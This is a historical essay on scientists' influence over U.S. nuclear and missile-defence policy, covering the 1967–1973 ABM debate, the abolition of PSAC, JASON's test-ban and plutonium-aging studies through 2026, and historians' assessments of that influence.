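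Members who defended the barrier stressed its purpose. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had gone to Vietnam to help install it, later compared it to a perfect minefield or a fence. He said that if the North Vietnamese knew they could not get through, they would not come, and "you don't hurt anybody." Dyson thought his friends had worked on the barrier in good conscience, believing it would save many lives, and he did not condemn them. Both men were describing the scientists' intentions, which did not answer the protesters' complaint about what the military had done with the scientists' work.

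The more general defense was that an insider could influence decisions that an outsider could only protest. George Rathjens, who headed IDA's weapons evaluation division, had already considered this argument in an April 1966 letter to Kistiakowsky. He wrote that the bombing of North Vietnam had nearly made him resign. He had stayed because he might have more influence inside than by leaving abruptly, but he could not tell whether this was right or "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing." Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same way about Vietnam. He also had misgivings about the summer study, but he would take part because he knew of "no obviously better alternative."

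## The dispute over missile defence, 1967 to 1973

Kistiakowsky was already advising Robert McNamara on the Vietnam barrier when McNamara took him to see President Johnson about missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down Soviet warheads on their way to American cities. Government scientists had argued privately against such a system for years, and Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson had all declined to deploy one. In 1967 Johnson gave the system's supporters part of what they wanted, and several of the scientists took their case to Congress and the public.

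### Why the attacker seemed likely to win

The Army's system, Nike-X, used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would fly more than 400 nautical miles and meet incoming warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint would climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and attack whatever got past Spartan, but only within about 25 miles of its launcher.

Space has no air to slow a light object down, so a cheap decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead and look much like it on radar. Air resistance separates the two as they fall into the atmosphere, which is why Sprint was designed to intercept warheads there. But Sprint protected such a small area that an attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside it and let the wind carry the fallout in.

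The attacker could also blind the radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which creates a region that radar cannot see through. The defender's own interceptors could cause the same blackout. Raising the radar's frequency helps, but makes a long-range radar more expensive. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* admitted that nobody knew how many explosions the Soviets would need to black out the American radars.

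Cost was another problem. Suppose an attacker buys one more missile for $10 million and loads it with a warhead and nine decoys that the defender cannot tell from it. The defender has to shoot at all ten objects. McNamara's smaller version of Nike-X had 2,300 interceptors and would cost $9.9 billion, or about $4.3 million per interceptor, including its share of the radars. Ten interceptors would therefore cost $43 million, even if none missed. If the radars could pick out the warhead, the defender would need only one interceptor and would spend less than the attacker. The attacker can also aim ten extra warheads at any one of 25 cities. Because Sprint cannot reach from one city to the next, the defender needs ten more Sprints at each, or 250 in all.

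McNamara estimated how many Americans would die in a Soviet first strike in 1976. The estimates for each ABM system also assumed better air defense and more fallout shelters.

| American ABM system | Cost of the system | Deaths if the Soviets did not respond | Deaths if they added missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | Not applicable |
| Local defense of 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
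| Local defense of 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara concluded that a defense against the Soviets would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense." Yet by his own figures, the larger system would still have saved 25 million lives after the Soviets responded. The Joint Chiefs argued that saving some lives justified the expense, according to the Office of the Historian.

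The attacker's cost advantage also depended on how many Americans Moscow thought it had to be able to kill to deter the United States. If the number was 22 million, the Soviets could offset every $4 of American spending with $1. If it was 44 million, they would have to match American spending, and if it was 66 million, they would have to spend more than the Americans.

The government's experts did not all agree either. Frederick Seitz, chairman of the Defense Science Board, reported in a letter introducing its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) that a task force thought the country could quickly deploy an effective defense against China and possibly against the Soviet Union. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and a leading critic of the ABM, conceded in Time's *The ABM* that people without vital data picked reasonable-looking numbers "to make whatever point serves our purpose."

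### The meeting of January 4, 1967

Four past and present science advisers attended the meeting with Johnson: James Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who then held the post. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, also attended. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to deploy Nike-X around 25 cities. According to the White House notes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), all five scientists opposed him.

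Kistiakowsky said a large ABM system would speed up the arms race until "all hope would be lost" for arms control. Wiesner, who had spent much of his career on defensive systems, now believed the offense would always overcome them. York wanted to continue vigorous research but deploy nothing for the time being. The historian Benjamin Wilson has since criticized advisers like York for this combination.

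The scientists were less united about a "thin" system to stop a few Chinese missiles or an accidental launch. Kistiakowsky expected irresistible pressure to expand it and said China could get around it by exploding a dirty bomb off the American coast. Killian saw no need for a thin system, but called it the most sensible choice if politics required a first step. Hornig was inclined to support one if it would help in talks with the Soviets. McNamara warned that "once you start you are pregnant" and called the decision "marginal."

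In Johnson's summary, the Chiefs wanted a full missile defense and the scientists opposed it, but a thin system might help negotiations. That June China tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's proposal to limit defenses. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, adds that Johnson feared Republicans would accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. Richard Nixon threatened to make a similar accusation on September 14. Four days later McNamara announced a thin system, soon named Sentinel, to defend against China.

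McNamara spent much of the speech arguing against a larger system. He named seven scientists who had unanimously advised against trying to protect the population from a Soviet attack. In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel call this misleading because all the scientists except John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had also opposed the system he was announcing. The notes of the January meeting only partly support this complaint. Killian and Hornig had not ruled out a thin system, and the notes contain no statement from Foster or Harold Brown, another of the seven.

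Johnson heard the scientists' advice in person and followed it on the larger question, refusing to build the large system. But McNamara had already reached the same conclusion, and he had told the meeting that defending 25 cities would cost $40 billion over ten years. Johnson would probably have refused even without hearing from the scientists.

### Taking the argument to the suburbs

Hans Bethe had begun preparing for a public debate before the decision. He gave a lecture on missile defense in June 1967 and then got the Pentagon's permission to add material that had been secret. He and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had worked on the Vietnam barrier, turned their talks into an article in the March 1968 *Scientific American*. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin describes the article as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. Bethe and Garwin explained how an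 attacker could get missiles past a defense with fairly inexpensive devices, and argued that China, as well as the Soviet Union, could do this.

The article gave scientists around the country the technical case against Sentinel, but the Army's choice of sites did more to interest their neighbors in the issue. Spartan's long range would have let the Army put Sentinel bases far from any city. In *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel report that eight of the first ten areas the Army chose to survey were near big cities. They blame Foster and his deputy for this. Foster wanted to be able to expand Sentinel into a defense against the Soviets, and city sites would make that easier.

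In Seattle, scientists at the University of Washington helped the mayor and local groups oppose a site inside the city. One of them, the physicist Edward Stern, had a clearance and received a secret briefing. He told the others he could not give details but that their arguments were right.

Physicists from the AEC's Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, led local opposition to the missile site as private citizens. When an Army colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from the city the missiles could be, they told reporters how to work it out from Spartan's published range. They also handed out maps of the sixty square miles that one warhead would flatten and burn if it exploded by accident. At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the site.

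The Argonne physicists knew that an accidental explosion was very unlikely. Most scientists who opposed the ABM worried far more about the arms race, but that had never alarmed suburban residents. Like the JASON members who left ethics out of their Vietnam study, the physicists emphasized the argument most likely to persuade their audience. Their warning was not false, though, and the government conceded in its own handbook on nuclear weapons that accidental explosions were possible.

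In February 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel. In March Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would use nearly the same equipment but would mainly protect the silos of Minuteman, the country's land-based nuclear missile. Safeguard would have up to twelve sites, away from the cities.

### The Senate divides

The Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opponents of the ABM in its 1968 hearings. In March 1969 a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore began to call them, including Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York. Nixon's staff looked for scientists who would support Safeguard. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, sent a colleague the names of people who "probably favor the ABM," under the title "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM."

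Nearly all the sitting members of PSAC thought Safeguard made no sense, but the administration asked them to keep that view confidential. It apparently made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a limited deployment. Pentagon officials also cited scientists who disagreed with them. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as someone he had consulted. Panofsky testified two days later that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he considered Safeguard unwise.

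In 1970 Foster told the senators that a panel he had deliberately filled with both critics and supporters had reported that the equipment would "do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do." Two of its members, Sidney Drell and the JASON founder Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the panel had taken no such position. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless," meaning senseless from any direction. When the Pentagon released the panel's report, it showed that the members thought a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman was possible and had not agreed about defending against China. Foster could describe the panel's advice however he liked as long as the report was secret and the members kept quiet.

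In March 1969 an aide warned Nixon that even a modified system would lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied hard, and his administration persuaded some senators that Safeguard would be a useful bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union. On August 6 the Senate split 50–50 on the key vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor. The next year the Armed Services Committee approved two more Minuteman sites but refused four sites meant mainly for defense against China.

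### Who produced the 1972 treaty?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited each country to 200 interceptors at two sites, one near its capital and one elsewhere. Laird told Congress that he had accepted these limits because, after trying for three and a half years to get the full Safeguard system authorized, he no longer expected Congress to agree.

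Laird's explanation is the best evidence that the opposition affected the outcome, although he may have found it convenient to blame Congress for a treaty that many supporters of missile defence disliked. Cost had probably already ruled out a heavy defence of the cities, but Safeguard was much cheaper and Nixon wanted it.

Local protest drove the missiles out of the suburbs and made the ABM a national issue. Residents near Boston led the opposition on their own initiative, so there would have been some protest even without the scientists. The physicists mattered more around Chicago. The Pentagon's own study of editorials found that newspapers which had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Argonne group's campaign started.

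Nixon's use of Safeguard as a bargaining chip makes it harder to credit the scientists with the treaty. If one more senator had voted against Safeguard in 1969, his negotiators would have had less to offer Moscow, and the treaty might have been harder to get. But if Nixon could have counted on Congress to approve all twelve sites, he would have had less reason to trade them away. The scientists and their allies in Congress probably reduced the size of the system, and the administration's insistence on building part of it may have helped secure Soviet agreement.

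Wiesner said in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* that opponents had limited the ABM to "a modest waste of money," a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. The final cost was well above that, at more than $30 billion in 2010 prices by Spinardi's account. The Army finished only one site, in North Dakota, which became fully operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. McNamara and Kistiakowsky had wrongly warned that a small system would be nearly impossible to stop, but their warnings may have helped to stop this one.

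### The end of PSAC

Nixon announced Safeguard three days before anyone in his administration consulted PSAC about it. The committee's members and consultants opposed him on other projects too. In 1969 Garwin reviewed the supersonic transport, a planned airliner, for Nixon and strongly criticized it. The administration refused to release his report, and he later testified to Congress against the airliner.

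In the autumn of 1972 PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, recalls arriving late and finding the members on their way out. "We've been fired," Luis Alvarez told him. Alvarez had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, so the committee's members were not all doves. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the White House Office of Science and Technology, whose staff had supported the science adviser. Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation, took over many of its duties, but its military work went to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. PSAC and the office had existed partly to check what *Advice and Dissent* calls the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies, so abolishing them left the Pentagon with one less outside critic at the White House. Congress could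 have objected to the reorganization within 60 days but did not.

Stever considers the public dissent an immediate cause but thinks it too simple an explanation on its own. The National Security Council's staff had taken over much of PSAC's military role since Kennedy's time, while the science advisers had taken on subjects such as food and car emissions. Johnson had also begun to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War. Nixon might therefore have abolished the committee even if its members had stayed out of the ABM debate.

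The scientists who testified did not suffer as Oppenheimer had. They kept their careers and could still speak to Congress. But the committee lost its place in the White House, and that included members who had kept their objections private as the administration asked. Those who spoke out lost less than it seems, because the president had already stopped listening to them. Later presidents lost more, because they had no committee of independent scientists who could read the Pentagon's secret proposals and tell them which ones would not work.

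## JASON, nuclear testing and the fight over its contract, 1992 to 2026

After Nixon abolished PSAC, JASON was one of the few groups of scientists outside the weapons laboratories that could still study classified information about the American stockpile. In 1995 the Department of Energy asked JASON whether the United States could safely give up nuclear tests, a question PSAC had argued over in the 1950s.

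The United States exploded its last nuclear test device in September 1992, and that year Congress suspended testing and required it to end by September 1996. Los Alamos and Livermore still hoped to test before the deadline, and in the spring of 1993 their officials presented proposed tests to Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who had written a memo against testing, was also invited, as he recalls in the Arms Control Association's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). President Clinton decided that summer not to test.

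Governments then began negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also ban the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty had allowed. American negotiators wanted an exception for "hydronuclear" tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT. The Pentagon wanted the right to conduct tests equivalent to as much as 500 tons of TNT.

### What a small test could show

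Sidney Drell, who had contradicted the Pentagon over missile defense in 1970, chaired JASON's study. Its fourteen authors included Freeman Dyson, Richard Garwin and four veterans of the weapons laboratories, whose experience made it hard for supporters of testing to argue that the panel did not understand warheads. John Kammerdiener and John Richter had designed weapons at Los Alamos, Seymour Sack had designed them at Livermore, and Robert Peurifoy had been a senior engineer at Sandia.

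A modern warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium shell known as the pit. Deuterium and tritium gas inside the pit then strengthens the explosion, as in the booster the GAC had supported in 1949. Without this "boosting," the primary is too weak to set off the second stage, which provides most of the energy. The panel therefore had to judge whether an old or rebuilt primary would still boost.

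In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues drew on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them of modern weapons. For each type of warhead, they examined the margin between the lowest yield expected from the primary and the lowest yield needed. They judged every margin adequate and thought the laboratories could easily increase them, for example by replacing the boost gas more often. They also reviewed past faults that had required a nuclear test to find or fix. Most of these faults had come from incomplete design work, and they believed the laboratories had corrected them.

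The panel then considered what tests of different sizes would add.

| Size of test | What it could show | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accidental detonation of the explosives would produce a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Some value, but only if testing never stops |
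| More than about 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the second stage | Possibly necessary after a very serious fault |

The case for 500-ton tests was the hardest to dismiss. The panel accepted that if a primary ignited its boost gas in such a test, designers could estimate its full yield with some confidence. But the worry was about parts that the laboratories would remanufacture decades later, perhaps by different methods, and tests in the first few years of a treaty could not check those. To check them, the United States would have to keep testing indefinitely, and the treaty would then limit the size of tests instead of banning them.

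The panel concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban, as long as it could withdraw if a grave problem appeared. The panel assumed the country would develop no new weapon designs, and it insisted on steady support for "stockpile stewardship," the Energy Department's program to maintain warheads through inspection, computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments.

### Did the study persuade Clinton?

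In an account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Garwin says the panel finished its summary on August 3 and a senator quoted from it out of context the next day to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. He says the Energy Department released the full summary that day. On August 11 Clinton announced that he would seek a "zero-yield" treaty, with no exception for small explosions. The Independent reported that months of argument within the defense establishment seemed "to have been decided by an experts' report."

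In his 1995 *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton cited assurances from Energy Secretary O'Leary and the laboratory directors but did not mention JASON. According to an oral history at the Nuclear Museum, the directors had discussed what tests of different sizes would offer with O'Leary and military commanders at a "Confidence Conference."

Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, emphasized diplomacy. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), the agencies all agreed that they would need no tests once stewardship was fully working, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried about finding a fundamental fault in an essential warhead before then, but Bell said the chances of negotiating a 500-ton limit were "very remote." Clinton instead promised to consider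 withdrawing from the treaty if such a fault appeared. JASON had suggested this too, but withdrawal clauses were standard in treaties, so officials could have thought of it without JASON.

The Washington Post's *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995) noted that Clinton had pledged in January to press harder for a permanent ban. France also appeared to accept zero yield the day before his announcement. He would therefore probably have rejected the 500-ton tests even without JASON, and the study mostly gave him political cover for that decision. It may have changed his mind about hydronuclear tests. American negotiators had defended an exception for those tests for 18 months, but it became much harder to justify once experienced designers had said they were of little use.

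### What the laboratories got

In 1963 Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for a treaty by promising more underground tests. Clinton offered the weapons laboratories a research program costing billions of dollars. He also promised to maintain the laboratories and keep the country ready to resume testing. Officials would have to certify every year that the weapons were still safe and reliable.

Greg Mello, an activist in New Mexico, had criticized this bargain in February 1995 in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship*. He argued that an earlier JASON review had treated stewardship as "compensation" to the laboratories for losing their tests and had not examined which projects were essential. He thought JASON lacked independence because Drell and many other members had close connections to the Energy Department.

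Conservatives distrusted Drell for a different reason. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that he had chaired a 1990 panel that considered tests necessary. But that panel had studied how to make weapons safer while the laboratories were still designing new ones, whereas the 1995 study assumed that this work had stopped.

Mello's objection casts more doubt on JASON's support for stewardship than on its advice about testing. If ties to the laboratories had biased the panel, it would more likely have favored the tests that many weapons scientists wanted, so its rejection of small tests is fairly credible. Its support for stewardship deserved more skepticism because that was an expensive program at those same laboratories.

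The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification required two-thirds in favor. Pierce Corden, a former American arms control official, describes hurried hearings and three days of debate. Senators doubted that the country could maintain its weapons without explosive tests, detect cheating by others, or gain much security from the treaty. JASON had addressed only the first concern, and its answer did not satisfy most senators. The United States still did not resume testing, so the halt continued as a policy that any president could reverse.

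### How long does a pit last?

Without tests, the government needed to know how plutonium changes with age. Only about one in 300 atoms of plutonium-239 decays over a century, which barely changes the metal's composition, but each decay emits a fast particle that knocks nearby atoms out of place and then becomes helium. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that scientists worried the damage might crack the metal or helium bubbles might weaken it.

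In 2006 JASON concluded that most primaries had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years." Opponents of the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, cited this finding against it. FAS expected the study to change little, because it thought the project's real purpose was to preserve the production system.

In 2009 JASON examined the programs that refurbish warheads to extend their lives, and found no evidence that aging or refurbishment had made the deployed warheads harder to certify. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, wrote that this finding should "drive a stake through the heart" of replacement warheads. But JASON also warned that the laboratories were in danger of losing the expertise they needed, partly because their work seemed unimportant, and supporters of new designs could use that warning in their favor.

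The next argument was about pit production. The United States had stopped making pits in large numbers when its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that now runs the weapons program, adopted a plan to make 80 a year in New Mexico and South Carolina.

In November 2019, JASON wrote a short letter on the aging of pits. It saw no impending problem with the stockpile, but complained that the laboratories had not given research on aging enough priority. It urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible," because building the factories would take so long that some pits would be eighty years old even if all went well. NNSA (2020) agreed with the letter when sending it to Congress and described its plan to make at least 80 pits a year, though the letter had not given a number.

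The next study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), was more reassuring. Researchers had begun to see some effects of aging after 2010, but JASON found that the plutonium was aging slowly and that the changes did not "call into question present weapons performance." JASON still wanted the country to be able to make pits, which "may be needed" if problems appeared later.

Although JASON reached its own conclusions, NNSA decided who could read them. The agency at first blacked out the whole unclassified summary of JASON's study, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that NNSA released the summary on August 7 but withheld the full study.

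Opponents of the factories, which may cost more than $30 billion, said the summary supported their case. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said in a news release that the "plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water" (Fretwell 2026, *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*). NNSA interpreted the document differently. The summary line above *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund 2026) says that elite scientists consider the problem nonexistent. This overstates JASON's findings, since JASON reported that the pits were aging and it supported a production capability.

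Spaulding and Asplund have a stronger argument when they say that the study does not justify making 80 pits a year, much less 205. The pits in the stockpile are only about 37 to 48 years old. But the government may also want pits for new warheads or a larger arsenal, and research on aging cannot show whether it should have them.

### Who controls JASON?

JASON has always chosen its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which then funded the group, tried to appoint three members, and JASON refused. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, the Pentagon transferred the funding to its research and engineering office after a public quarrel. JASON kept control of its membership but needed a new sponsor within the Pentagon.

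On March 28, 2019, that office canceled the competition for JASON's next five-year contract, three days before the old one expired. Aftergood (2019) explains in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that other agencies could also order studies through the contract, so ending it threatened their work as well as the Pentagon's.

The Pentagon said it now needed only one study and that the change made economic sense. JASON cost about $7 million a year, out of a budget of $700 billion. Aftergood suspected that disagreements with government policy had played a part, but no document has shown this. Some former officials doubted that the group mattered much. One told Defense News that the only JASON study they had come across in over a decade of intelligence work "didn't really represent reality."

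NNSA issued a temporary contract on April 25 because it wanted three studies finished. In May, members of Congress from both parties asked the Pentagon to find JASON a permanent home. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to restore the old arrangement, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, but the House added $3 million, as FAS reported in December 2020.

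One of the three studies was the 2019 letter on pits, so NNSA, which wanted to build the factories, had just rescued the group advising on them. The rescue left JASON more dependent on a customer with a strong interest in its answers, but there is no sign that this affected the letter. JASON had worked for NNSA before the crisis, and its 2026 study, also for NNSA, was less helpful to the agency.

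In 2026 JASON was still working through MITRE, the nonprofit corporation that manages its studies. Congress had ordered JASON's latest study, which gave the group some protection it had lacked when it relied on the Pentagon's goodwill.

### Trump's call to resume testing

On October 29, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions, and some people thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that it regularly does so without nuclear explosions.

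In Losey's *Experts* (2025), specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so its rivals probably have more to learn from new ones.

In March 2026 the administration had still not decided what to do about nuclear testing. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that nobody had discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground explosions. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported that he accused Russia and China of testing secretly and called American abstention an "intolerable disadvantage." Both countries denied the charge, and some experts questioned it.

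The laboratories gave Trump no technical reason to test. In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate that their leaders and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the weapons as reliable, but he added that the president might want a test for "other reasons." Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, agreed with Wright on the technical question and said the decision was also political and belonged to the president. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported these remarks from the hearing in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. It also reported that Williams had recently said he opposed new explosive tests and was ready to advise the White House against them.

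The annual certification that Wright cited dates from Clinton's 1995 decision. Thirty years later, officials still had to state whether the weapons needed testing. That made it difficult for Trump to justify a test on technical grounds, but it did not stop him from ordering one for political reasons.

On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the experiment imitated the type of muffled explosion that China is accused of carrying out. In 1959, Albert Latter described the same method of hiding a test, which helped make a wider test ban look unsafe. Better detection could help show whether DiNanno's accusation, on which he based his case for testing, is true.

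## How historians have judged the scientists' influence

In 1962, the political scientist Robert Gilpin published one of the first full studies of the scientists' influence, while American and Soviet diplomats were still arguing about test-ban inspections. Judgments have changed a good deal since then, partly because historians gained access to secret files. Historians also began to ask whether scientists had done more to drive the arms race than to restrain it.

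### Divided experts and an effective lobby

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Gilpin examined the disputes over the hydrogen bomb and the test ban. He found that scientists disagreed about policy much as politicians did, and sorted them into schools. Some thought the arms race itself was the main danger and wanted the United States to lead in limiting it. Teller and his allies wanted to keep improving weapons as long as the Soviet Union remained closed and hostile. Others wanted to contain the Soviet Union militarily but limit the weapons used to do it.

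Gilpin also doubted that advisers could separate their technical findings from their political assumptions. His account helps explain why scientific advice rarely settled anything. A president who heard both Teller and Rabi could side with the one he already agreed with, and that adviser would then look more influential than he was.

Gilpin's schools classify arguments better than they classify scientists, because most of the leading physicists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb at least once. Galison and Bernstein showed this after 1974, when the government released most of the GAC's 1949 report.

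Alice Kimball Smith was more hopeful in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), her history of the scientists' movement from 1945 to 1947. She credited the movement with helping to defeat the May–Johnson bill and win a civilian commission, and with teaching Congress and the public what the bomb meant. The movement did not achieve international control, which mattered most to many of its members.

Smith knew these scientists well, which gave her excellent sources and a reason to judge them kindly. She had lived at Los Alamos during the war, and her husband, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, signed the GAC's majority annex against the Super. The period she chose also affects her verdict, because the book ends before the loyalty investigations of the late 1940s did their worst damage to the movement.

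### What the wartime files showed

In the early 1970s the government opened many of the Manhattan Project's records. Martin Sherwin used them in *A World Destroyed* (1975) to argue that Roosevelt had settled much of the policy before Truman took office. Roosevelt rejected Bohr's proposal in 1944 and so chose to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, with its postwar value in mind. In articles from 1975 onward, Barton Bernstein argued that Truman and his advisers had inherited the assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon and would be used when ready, so they saw little reason to look for ways to avoid using it. Sherwin gave more weight to the hope of gaining an advantage over Moscow, which Bernstein regarded as a bonus.

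On this view, Franck and Szilard failed because they were opposing a plan that officials saw no need to defend. This fits the evidence well. Over lunch, the Interim Committee dismissed the idea of a demonstration. Wellerstein's more recent claim that Truman never weighed the bombing as a single decision also supports this view.

Even though the assumption was widespread, senior officials could still change the plan. Stimson took Kyoto off the target list, and Truman stopped further atomic attacks after Nagasaki. Sherwin and Bernstein's evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that scientists without a powerful sponsor could not change the plan in the summer of 1945. It is of little help in judging later disputes, when scientists could appeal to the Senate or to newspaper readers.

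### Scientists as promoters of weapons

Solly Zuckerman was a British zoologist who became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in 1960 and later to the whole government. In lectures and books of the early 1980s, he argued that the arms race was driven mostly by scientists and engineers in the weapons laboratories. They thought of a new warhead or an improvement to an old one, and the armed forces then found a military need for it. If he was right, the few eminent advisers who urged restraint had little influence compared with the thousands of colleagues who were developing new weapons.

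The hydrogen bomb supports Zuckerman's view, since Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller were campaigning for it weeks before the Joint Chiefs formally asked for one. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that new American weapons tended to start with researchers, who then looked for allies in the military and Congress, while Soviet weapons more often started with top leaders responding to what the Americans had done.

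Yet Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since the war and got little support for it until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Scientists could propose a weapon but could not make a government adopt it. Zuckerman was also generalizing from his own career in government, and he did not count how many of the laboratories' ideas were never adopted.

### Ideas that crossed the border

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made the most ambitious claim for the scientists' success. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he described the early American arms controllers as an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. They came to believe in the late 1950s that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. Some of them joined or advised Kennedy's administration,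 and others explained the idea to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings. Adler saw the 1972 treaty on missile defence as the idea's main result.

The Soviet change of mind about missile defences is the best evidence that the scientists had influence. When Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at a Pugwash conference in 1964 that such defences would speed up the arms race, the Soviet participants were unconvinced. Premier Kosygin rejected the same argument from McNamara in 1967, but five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

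Evangelista used Soviet sources and interviews in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to examine how such ideas reached the leadership. He found that the Soviet system made it hard for scientists to get a hearing, but that those who reached the leader could have a large effect because few people could obstruct his decisions. In 1986, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American seismologists set up instruments near its test site in Kazakhstan, a kind of access Soviet leaders had resisted for decades. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, had arranged this with a private American group.

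Private contacts may also have led to a later agreement, under which Russia sold the United States uranium from its weapons for use as reactor fuel. In the *Frank von Hippel Oral History* from Columbia's AC4, the interviewer tells von Hippel that he was central to the deal's early history and that it might not have happened without him. An interviewer's compliment is weak evidence, though this claim is more specific than most.

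It is hard to tell how far the scientists persuaded governments and how far governments acted out of self-interest. By 1972 Soviet leaders had seen the Senate approve part of the Safeguard missile defense system, and they had good reason to fear competing with the United States in radars and computers. They might have signed the ABM Treaty without accepting the American scientists' argument against missile defenses. The seismologists' success also did not extend to American testing policy. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and he resumed in 1987.

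### How governments contained dissent

Other historians have asked what governments did to the scientists. Jessica Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), studied the loyalty investigations that began in the late 1940s. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon a weak link in atomic security. Condon had quit Los Alamos over compartmentalization and now ran the National Bureau of Standards. Wang argued that such attacks pushed the Federation of American Scientists away from mass politics and toward quiet lobbying on behalf of individuals. She thus explained why the movement Smith had described, which won part of what it wanted, did not keep growing.

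Paul Rubinson argued in *Redefining Science* (2016) that scientists were controlled in a subtler way, as officials and leading scientists came to treat technical objections as proper science and moral ones as mere politics. An adviser who said that a weapon would not work could keep advising the government, but Linus Pauling, who said that testing was wrong, had no such role and came under suspicion.

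The four JASON physicists who left ethics out of their study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam had accepted the rule that insiders should argue on technical grounds, not moral ones. This rule left critics vulnerable, because an argument that a weapon will not work loses its force when someone makes it work, as Oppenheimer found in 1951. But technical arguments were also the ones that senators could use against the Pentagon in 1969.

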